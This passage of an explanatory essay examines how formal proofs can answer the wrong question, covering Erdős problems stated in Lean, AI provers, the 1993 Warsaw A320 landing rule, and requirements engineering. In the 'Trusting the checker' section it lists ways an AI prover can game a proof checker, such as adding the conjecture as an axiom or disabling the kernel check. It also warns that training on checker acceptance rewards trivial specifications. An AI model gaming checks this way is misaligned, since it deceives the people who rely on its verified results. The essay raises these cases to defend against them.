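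A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the problem may just be hard. A prover cannot detect an error that turns one hard problem into another, as happened with seven of the 14 in the audit. Contributors therefore also test their definitions directly. For example, trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would immediately expose the faulty definition above. These tests and basic facts about definitions make up more than a third of the library.

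### Problem #124 and the missing restriction

Almost half of the library's statements come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), when a problem was ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. So an Erdős problem is usually translated twice, from the papers to the website and then from the website to Lean.

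Problem #124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of given bases. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, then 1, 7, 49, 343 and so on. Each listed power can be used at most once in a sum. Erdős asked whether such sums can make every sufficiently large number, provided that the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

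This is easy, because each base supplies its own 1. In order of size, the blocks are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Under an old result called Brown's criterion, the blocks can make every whole number if the first is 1 and no block exceeds the total of those before it by more than 1. The blocks before 27 add up to 42 and can make everything from 1 to 42. Adding 27 extends the range to 69, which includes the next block, 49. Erdős's condition on the fractions guarantees that every block meets the criterion, because before a block of size x, the powers of a base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the powers of all the bases add up to at least x − 1.

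The harder version leaves out the 1s. The blocks are then 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, which can't make 5, 8 or 15, and a proof has to show that the gaps eventually stop. The missing condition excluded the 1s, so omitting it made the problem easier, whereas omitting a condition usually makes a theorem harder to prove.

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the easy version at the request of the mathematician Boris Alexeev. Accounts differ on where the flaw was. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, suspected that it was in DeepMind's Lean statement (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion opened by Nguyễn, 2025). Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, wrote that Erdős himself "omitted a key hypothesis". *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement at first contained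 an extra hypothesis.

These accounts are compatible because they describe separate faults. Bloom explained in the discussion that Erdős and three co-authors had asked the hard version in 1996, and that Erdős alone asked the easy one in two obscure collections published in 1997. The website's wording followed the easy version. Whoever translated it into Lean mistakenly added a condition, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the error didn't affect the result. The proof therefore settles the easy problem completely and, as far as Bloom could see, has no bearing on the 1996 one.

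Nobody knows whether Erdős left the condition out by mistake. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and written it down wrongly. But Bloom also found it odd that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős could have asked the easy question on purpose.

Buzzard asked for two checks before anyone got excited, neither of which Lean's kernel can do. Somebody who cared about the problem had to confirm that the Lean statement represented Erdős's idea, and somebody had to confirm that the problem wasn't already solved in the literature.

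### Problems #978 and #728

Problem #978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that doesn't factor into simpler ones. The question on the website was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many whole numbers n, meaning no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. For k = 5, this means f(n) is not a multiple of any prime cubed, such as 8 or 27.

The polynomial f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8 shows why that wording was too loose. It doesn't factor, but the product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so f(n) is too. For example, f(5) is 128 and f(6) is 728. No value is cube-free, so the answer for this polynomial is trivially no. *Formal Conjectures* reports that several attempts to state the problem in Lean led to a new wording that requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and excludes polynomials like this one. A number theorist would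 probably have excluded them automatically, but trying to state the problem exactly in Lean improved the version that people read.

Adding a missing condition was not enough to fix Problem #728, because people first had to decide what the problem meant. Suppose that n!(a + b − n)! is a multiple of a!b!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The question is how large the gap a + b − n can be. Erdős and his co-authors were interested in gaps slightly larger than log n, which is about 14 when n is a million. But taken literally, the question has a trivial answer, because if a and b both equal n, the two products are identical and the gap is n.

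*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how mathematicians dealt with an ambiguous problem statement. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof resolved one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that one. People on the Erdős Problems forum discussed the wording, settled on the version they regarded as the real problem, and concluded that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and by January 6 Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of it.

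The proof's final form covers gaps within any chosen range of multiples of log n and keeps a and b well below n. It therefore satisfies both repairs of the wording, one limiting the size of the gap and the other limiting a and b, so it no longer matters which Erdős would have chosen. But he died in 1996, so only the judgment of the forum's members connects the theorem to his question. They knew what would make the question interesting and were probably right, but their judgment was different in kind from the kernel's check of the proof.

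### Correct answers to the wrong question

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common the problem is beyond these three cases. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, an AI system built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The system wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean.

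| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the system's own verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark definitely right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

The other 50 technically correct answers validly answered questions that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and many of them were trivial. Sometimes the error was in Erdős's papers or on the website. More often, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the website's conventions. For example, mathematicians use "complete" in a strong and a weak sense, and a problem may be hard in one sense and easy in the other.

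Lean would have caught the 137 wrong answers but not the 50 misread questions, which are more than a quarter of the 187 failures. It would also have settled a disagreement over the original answer to Problem #1051, which relied at one point on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". Four of the five mathematicians who graded the answer accepted this and one thought it too vague, and they still disagreed after discussion.

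A team that compares each answer with the website can still miss an error in the problem statement itself. Problem #75 is whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. Aletheia correctly answered the problem as posted, and the website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper, though he had stated it properly elsewhere.

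The hardest part of grading was finding out whether a solution already existed in the literature, though the graders had expected judging correctness to take the most work. Finding earlier solutions kept reducing the number of new results, which Feng and colleagues at one point counted as nine. The first version of their paper reported five, the figure given in the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), and the current version reports four.

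Formal statements don't remove the ambiguity either. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed a DeepMind system that had attempted 353 Erdős statements in Lean and resolved nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. Problem #741 can be read in three ways because it uses the word "density", roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. If the share keeps rising and falling as one counts further, mathematicians can use the highest level it keeps returning to (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density). The system disproved the claim for sets whose share settles down to an exact value, and proved it for upper density. The claim remains open for lower density.

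For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 conjectures for testing AI systems, Bloom chose the reading that best captured the spirit of each problem. He also checked each of the 18 statements that a program had translated into Lean. He is well placed to do this because he has spent years on these problems, but both steps still depend on one person's judgment.

### The Navier–Stokes prize

The most famous recent case involves the equations that describe how a fluid such as water flows. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow must stay smooth forever or can break down, with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. Under Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, a proof of any one of four alternatives is enough.

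| | In unlimited space | In space that repeats like a tiling |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth | A | B |
| Some smooth start and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown | C | D |

In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that flows subject to an outside force can break down, which covers C and D. The force must be smooth and fade over time, so an infinitely strong force cannot be used to cause the breakdown.

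A and C could both be true. A proof that a fluid can break down with no force would also prove C, because the force in C may be zero. But a proof of C that uses a carefully designed force leaves open whether a fluid left to itself can ever break down. If the proof is right, it shows that the equations can break down under some reasonable conditions, but the question about a fluid with no force remains open.

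It is up to mathematicians to decide whether the real question is the version with a force or the one without. Fefferman wrote in the official statement that he was giving solvers some leeway while "retaining the heart of the problem", so he evidently regarded a breakdown with a force as close enough. A critic could reply that he offered this leeway before anyone knew which alternative could be proved, and that the version without a force is the more natural question about fluids. Both views are reasonable, and neither is an objection to the proof, which covers only C and D.

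The translation into Lean is more reliable here than in the Erdős cases. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the library's own statement of the problem and changed only technical details such as notation, so it couldn't tailor the translation to its proof. Formal proofs have also confirmed two other results announced in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, against statements already in the library. Any gap between the proof and the question people cared about therefore probably comes from the official wording.

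The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, a waiting period of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so verification by a proof checker is not enough to win.

### Trusting the checker

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel and be sure that it checked the proof. This matters more when the proof was written by an AI system that will try anything that might pass.

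Adamczewski and Bloom list the tricks they had to block. A submission could prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, or add the conjecture itself as an axiom. It could redefine a term in the conjecture to make the conjecture trivially true. It could also switch off the kernel's check, or run code that interferes with the verdict.

Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, compiles the submission in isolation, confirms that the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment.

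The kernel has had bugs. *Formal Conjectures* mentions that Lean users discussed an exploit, which the developers have since fixed. Such a bug is serious because, in ordinary logic, anything follows from a single contradiction. Repeating the sum-check protocol reduces the verifier's small chance of accepting a false claim, but rerunning a kernel with an exploitable bug does not help, because someone who knows the bug can get it to accept any false claim every time.

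A separately written kernel is a much better safeguard, because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Some exist, including Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof can guarantee that the physical machine running a program works. He was right, but a fault is extremely unlikely to make several machines and several kernels accept the same false proof. For most users, misstating the problem in the proof assistant is a much greater risk, because it can happen without anyone trying to cheat.

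### What a verified proof leaves out

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, look for simpler versions and use the result in their own work. Errors come to light along the way. A written-out formal proof is not what convinces them. The paper used this to argue against the hope of proving computer programs correct, since those proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would read them and this process would never start. It added that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one has to be informal itself.

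Some computer scientists were furious. Leslie Lamport replied that an election should not settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Edsger Dijkstra called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages.

Lamport was largely right on the narrow question of correctness, since Lean's kernel can check a proof that nobody has read or finds interesting. The remark about informal requirements has held up much better, as the Erdős problems show. De Millo and his co-authors were also right that mathematicians get more from reading a proof than the assurance that it is correct.

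For #728, Sothanaphan started from a Lean file that the kernel had already accepted and used ChatGPT to help turn it into an argument that people could follow. The proof relies on the fact that the number of times a prime p divides the binomial coefficient C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For instance, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The proof looks for values of m that produce many carries for every relevant prime at once.

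This explanation also led to new results. Tao noticed that the same method allows gaps far larger than log n. Sothanaphan found a general theorem that also covers Problems #729 and #401, which AI systems had solved a few days after this proof. He also saw how much the argument had in common with earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, and Pomerance then extended his own method to get very similar results. All of this came after the kernel had accepted the proof.

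A formal theorem can even be weaker than what its proof shows. Problem #74 concerns whether a network that is very nearly two-colorable can still need infinitely many colors. Here "very nearly" means that the network on any n points becomes two-colorable after deleting at most f(n) lines, where f grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proved in Lean that for some such f, three colors are always enough. Adamczewski and Bloom read the argument and found that it seems to work for a specific f, roughly log n divided by log log n. The Lean theorem doesn't include this f because it states only that some f exists.

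The kernel also does not measure a theorem's importance, and would accept a student exercise and a landmark theorem in the same way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them, #397, matched a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad team selection contest. Feng and colleagues judged that none of their four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

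AI systems have since solved much harder problems. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* so that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, though he calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Epoch AI, which runs the test, reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 within the standard budget of $300 per problem, and three more in additional attempts.

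One of those three was Problem #1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra disproved this. Its proof shows that counterexamples exist but not how large n must be. Bloom found the argument more natural after rewriting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" any of the five proofs, and describe Bloom's summaries as placeholders until human experts write full papers.

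## An aircraft's landing rule and other engineering specifications

A mistranslated conjecture wastes some of mathematicians' time and causes them a little embarrassment. Engineers also have to turn informal requirements into exact conditions, and if they choose the wrong condition, people can die even when the program follows it perfectly.

On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Nothing on board was broken, but none of the braking devices worked for the first nine seconds. The plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and a pilot and a passenger died.

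### How the computers decided that the plane had landed

An airliner slows down on a runway using wheel brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the plane's weight settles on the wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forward. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in flight. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a reverser deployed during the climb, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's designers had already guarded against this danger by having its computers block both devices until the plane had landed.

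No sensor detects "landed", so the designers replaced it with conditions that sensors in the landing gear could measure. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could extend if either of these was true:

- Both main landing legs carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each.
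- The wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).

The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both legs. The pilots had no way to override the computers.

Planes ahead had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. The tower had reported a wind partly from the right, and the crew lowered the right wing to counter it. But a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had changed direction. The flight recorders show a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. The right wheels touched first, and the pilots believed that both landing gear legs were on the ground.

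| Seconds after the right wheels touched | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left wheels touch, and the computers release the spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
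| About 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes start to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the physics from the report's data and his own estimates of the missing figures. The plane weighed about 58.8 tonnes. At an airspeed of 149 knots its wings still held up 49.5 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, so the plane could not have met the weight condition at that speed even with its wings level. Leyman estimates that a level landing would still have lost about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition also failed because the worn, lightly loaded tires aquaplaned, sliding over the water on the flooded runway instead of turning. The spoilers would have pressed the plane onto its wheels,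 but the computers kept them retracted until the wheels carried enough weight.

The landing rule was only one cause of the accident. The Warsaw commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, such as continuing to land with an excessive tailwind, and listed the design of the braking system as a further influence. Leyman estimated that removing only the delay would have stopped the plane at 2,745 m, 55 m before the end of the runway. He had to estimate so much that this margin is too small to show whether the plane would have stopped in time. He also found that the plane would have stopped at about 2,225 m if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) add two causes that the commission mentioned but left out of its conclusions, the runway surface and the earth bank.

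### Requirements, specifications and the world

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave give a precise account of how a program can meet its specification and still fail. Their example is a zoo turnstile. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying. The turnstile's computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier halfway, but none when a visitor enters. The programmer therefore has to write the specification in terms of pushes and assume that each push lets in one visitor. If two children squeeze through on one push, the computer has met its specification, but one child has got in without paying.

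They also ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile, admitting visitors in general, or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers could reasonably recommend selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. Someone has to choose among these before anyone can state the requirement exactly, and formal methods don't determine that choice.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as a formula:

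E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which mentions only what the machine can sense or control. E is the set of assumptions about the environment, the part of the world that the machine affects. The symbol ⊢ means R follows from E and S by logic alone.

Jackson's example of an elevator shows how the deduction works. Suppose R is that a rising car must stop within half an inch of the floor. E is that a sensor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. S requires the computer to switch off the motor as soon as the sensor turns on. The car then stops 0.25 inches below the floor, so R follows. If the brake wears out and the car coasts for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and someone could trip. The program and the deduction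 are still correct, but E is now false.

The same formula fits the rule for the A320's spoilers.

| Part | Content | Did it hold at Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|
| R | The pilots can use the spoilers whenever the plane is rolling along a runway, and never in flight | No, for nine seconds |
| S | The computers release the spoilers if both legs carry 6,300 kg or both sets of wheels exceed 72 knots, and otherwise block them | Yes |
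| E | A plane rolling along a runway at landing speed meets at least one of these conditions, and a plane in flight meets neither | No, the first half was false |
| E, S ⊢ R | The requirement follows from the other two | Yes |

*Requirements Errors*, a textbook chapter that uses a simplified version of the Warsaw accident, sorts such mistakes into three types. Engineers can misunderstand what people want, rely on a false assumption about the world, or reason wrongly from the assumptions to the requirement. The chapter classifies the Warsaw error as a false assumption. A proof checker can catch only the third type, wrong reasoning.

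The false half of E was also the safer half to get wrong. In the terms of interactive proofs, the rule checks the claim "this plane has landed". The designers put soundness first, meaning that a flying plane should never pass, and gave up some completeness, so a plane that had landed could fail the check for a while. The Lauda Air crash later confirmed that this was a sensible choice. But a plane that can't brake is also in danger, and nobody seems to have foreseen how long the check could keep failing.

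### Why a proof stops at the assumptions

A proof of E, S ⊢ R shows that the requirement is met if the assumptions are true, but, like the café owner's arithmetic, it can't show whether the assumptions are true.

Jackson explains that the two sides of the formula are so different because engineers have built computers so that a short formal description of their behavior is reliable for practical purposes. Designers made sure there is a definite answer to whether someone hit a particular key on a keyboard, but there may not be one to whether one car hit another in a traffic incident. Any general statement about the world can have an unlimited number of exceptions, and a formal argument about the world can't be more accurate than the link between its terms and the things they stand for.

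He recommends that engineers make that link as narrow as possible by picking a few basic terms that people can recognize reliably, writing down a rule for recognizing each one, and defining everything else from them. For example, "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers count, while "x is the genetic mother of y" is good enough for most systems. "Flight" is a bad basic term for an airline's software because a canceled flight may or may not be a flight, and one flight may use two planes. "Landed" turned out to be ambiguous too. A plane with its right wheels and nose wheel on the runway and most of its weight still on its wings has landed in one sense but not in another.

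Missing rules of this kind have contributed to other accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator showed operators that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator tracked only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied the A320's braking system, suggests that whenever a quantity in a specification stands for something in the outside world, engineers should add a second quantity with "sensed" in front of its name. Writing "sensed touchdown" would probably prompt them to consider how it might differ from touchdown.

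Assumptions about people can be even less reliable. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service replaced its paper system with software that chose which ambulance to send. An ambulance was supposed to arrive within 14 minutes of the first call. *Requirements Errors* lists the assumptions behind this goal, including that call takers enter the right location, that the ambulance's reported position is correct, and that the crew drives to its assigned incident and presses a button on arrival. Many of these were false. Ambulances took longer and longer to arrive, in one case 11 hours, until the control room gave up on the software. The official inquiry found that the computer system "did not fail in a technical sense".

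So the people who check E need to know about hospitals, runways or zoos. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, finds that confirming requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field. Zave goes further in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, writing that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

The formula leaves open where the machine ends and the environment begins. *Requirements reference models revisited* argues that models of this type fit poorly when engineers design a system in layers. The landing rule was a specification for Airbus, but it would be the requirement for a contractor writing the code, whose assumptions would concern the sensors. The contractor could do its job correctly, including checking every assumption in its own layer, without asking what happens on a flooded runway.

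### Bugs in software with a proof

Computer scientists have tested how much a proof is worth by looking for errors in programs that have one.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests of compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. Their tool wrote random programs in the language C, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and found some in every compiler it tested.

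One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the original code requires. The proof didn't cover the errors that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert. Some were in an unproved part that reads in the C code. Others came from the formal description of the processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. CompCert sometimes produced larger numbers, and the proof couldn't rule this out because it relied on that description. About six years of computing time spent on testing found no wrong code from the proved middle part, where every other compiler had errors.

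Pedro Fonseca and colleagues did something similar in 2017 for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems in which several computers have to keep their data consistent even if messages are lost or machines crash. By reading and testing the code, the team found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Matching part of Jackson's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the system to the network and operating system | 11 | E: assumptions about the surroundings |
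| The specification | 3 | S or R: the wrong statement |
| The verification tools | 2 | ⊢: the check itself |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers, and those in the tools could undermine the guarantee. Both studies are old and their counts don't describe today's software, but they found that proofs worked very well on what they covered and that the remaining errors were in the parts around it. Two studies can't show that this is always so, but they suggest that a client who receives proved software should spend her limited time on the specification and the connecting code, and hardly any on the proved part.

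### When an AI system writes the specification

Proving that a program meets its specification used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it. Language models have greatly reduced the work. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and measured how often off-the-shelf models could write a program together with a machine-checked proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct, 44 percent in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean.

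Here the specification was given. If a model also writes the specification, it can make the task trivial. For example, suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and the input is 3, 1, 2. The table shows which outputs would satisfy each of three possible specifications.

| Specification | 1, 2, 3 | Empty list | 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers never decrease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They never decrease, and the output is as long as the input | Yes | No | Yes |
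| They never decrease, and the output contains the same numbers, each equally often | Yes | No | No |

A program that always returns an empty list meets the first specification, and a proof checker will confirm that it does. Every correct sorting program also meets this specification, so it looks reasonable to a hurried reader, but it doesn't rule out incorrect programs. Every program would meet an even weaker specification that allowed any output.

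*VERINA* (2025), by Zhe Ye and colleagues, measured how often language models write correct specifications, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. A specification counted as correct only if it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. With one attempt at each part of a task, the best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code in 61.4 percent of cases, a correct specification in 51.0 percent and an acceptable proof in 3.6 percent.

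The last figure is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has written Lean proofs of conjectures that were open for decades. Models have probably become better at writing specifications too. But a stronger prover doesn't correct a wrong specification, and can make it more dangerous, because a weak prover fails often enough that people recheck the specification. If developers train a model on whether the checker accepts its proofs, and the model also writes the specifications, the training will favor specifications that are easy to meet. Human experts also write wrong specifications, as the audit of reviewed conjectures in Lean showed.

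Ye and colleagues judged the specifications largely by trying them on sample outputs, much as in the table. This takes little effort and catches the crude cases, but someone must already know some right and wrong answers. That is easy for sorting and much harder for a program that decides when a plane has landed, because the useful wrong answers come from situations nobody has thought of.

### Failure rates that no test can show

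Engineers also make claims that don't follow from any specification, such as how rarely a device will fail, and they can try to support these by testing. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which by convention means fewer than about one per billion flight hours.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to show this for software. If a system fails at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5 percent, so λT must be about 3. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is about three billion hours.

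| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the total testing time required rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then correct the fault, the software has changed, and strictly speaking they must restart the test.

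Repeated testing gives much weaker assurance here than repetition does in an interactive proof, because a program that fails only in rare weather passes nearly every test.

Even three billion hours of testing would not be enough if the testers got the conditions wrong. A simulator depends on assumptions about the world, and one that always compressed both shock absorbers on landing would have shown no failures of the A320's rule, however long it ran. Ordinary service is more realistic, but landings accumulate slowly. The plane that crashed at Warsaw had made 6,721 flights. Even if the rule had worked on every landing, that would have shown with 95 percent confidence only that it failed less than about once in 2,200 landings.

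### Redundancy, margins and inspecting the process

Since engineers can't test for such rates directly, they combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

One is redundancy. If two separate units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Testers can realistically confirm the failure rate of each unit, but they can't confirm the independence, and the whole gain depends on it. Two copies of the same program have the same bugs, and writing the program twice separately helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million test cases. The versions rarely failed, but several of them failed on the same case far more often than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish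 the independence of separately written programs by experiment at the failure rates aviation needs.

The spoiler rule also had a kind of redundancy, because either weight or wheel speed could release the spoilers. At Warsaw both conditions failed because the plane was too fast. Its wings carried most of its weight, so the tires slid instead of turning.

Safety margins provide another kind of evidence. The A320's manual gave a landing distance of 1,540 m for that weight on a wet runway without wind, including a safety factor of 1.667. The runway was 2,800 m long, but speed, tailwind, water, a late touchdown and the braking delay used up the whole runway. Leyman calculated that the landing rule would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin of 8 knots over the limit for windshear in Airbus's manual but only 3 knots over Lufthansa's. The crew arrived about 29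 knots too fast.

Safety margins suit physical structures better than software. A beam that holds twice its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended one. A program that works for two inputs can still fail for a value between them, so there is often no way to add such a margin.

Regulators therefore also inspect how people design and write the software. Under DO-178B, the standard for airborne software published in 1992, developers must show that they reviewed the requirements, that every piece of code traces to a requirement, and that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. The rules are strictest for the most critical programs. The standard assigns no failure rate to software developed this way. This evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns whether the code matches its requirements, which wasn't the problem at Warsaw. EASA's *CS 25.901 Installation*, the European regulator's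 guidance on assessing engine installations, describes itself as a supplement to the engineering and operational judgment that must form the basis of any finding of compliance.

### Why engineers should still write specifications

Formal specifications are still useful, partly because writing one exposes mistakes before anyone proves anything. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin formalized the description of the brakes in the A320's operating manual for pilots. He listed the system's possible states, drew an arrow for every possible change between them, and looked in the manual for the condition that causes each change. Four braking modes have only 12 possible changes, so a gap is hard to miss, and two arrows in his finished diagram are labeled only with question marks. He also found ambiguous phrases, conditions that could refer either to a lever's position or to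 the act of moving it, several terms for the same thing, and a mathematical error.

The literature on the accident has the same problem. One passage in the commission's report says that the wheel brakes needed a wheel speed of 72 knots. Another says that the 72-knot condition doesn't apply to the brakes, which depend on a reference speed that the system calculates. Leyman says the spoiler rule requires only one fast wheel, while the report says it requires fast wheels on both legs. Careful people wrote these accounts of a fatal accident, and a formal statement of the rules would have forced them to notice the disagreements.

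Writing the assumptions down also lets a critic challenge them. *Requirements Errors* recommends going through them one at a time and asking how each could be false. For the A320, somebody would have had to ask how a plane could be moving along a runway with too little weight on one landing gear leg and its wheels not turning. An engineer who knew about aquaplaning and crosswind landings could plausibly have answered that in an afternoon. That is easier to see after the accident, though, and a list of assumptions for a whole aircraft would be very long.

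An exact rule is also easy to repair once people have found the false assumption. Leyman notes that the larger Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main leg and the nose wheel on the ground. At Warsaw, the nose wheel touched down three seconds after the right wheels, so the same rule on the A320 could have released the spoilers about six seconds earlier. Leyman had also heard that Airbus later changed the A320 to reduce some of the lift immediately on touchdown. Either change requires new assumptions, for example that a plane never has one main leg and its nose wheel on the ground while the pilots still intend to fly. Someone has to check those assumptions against real landings too.

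## Office work graded by checklist or by formal rules

Airbus made the landing rule exact so that a computer could act on it. AI developers also restate informal requirements exactly, but usually because they need to score a model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For chess or arithmetic, a short program can compute the score. Nobody has such a program for a budget, a legal brief or a strategy memo, so developers must pay people to score the work or find a substitute that a machine can apply.

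### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the results. He added that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. By "easy to check" he means that a task has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
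3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Solutions can be ranked from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing.

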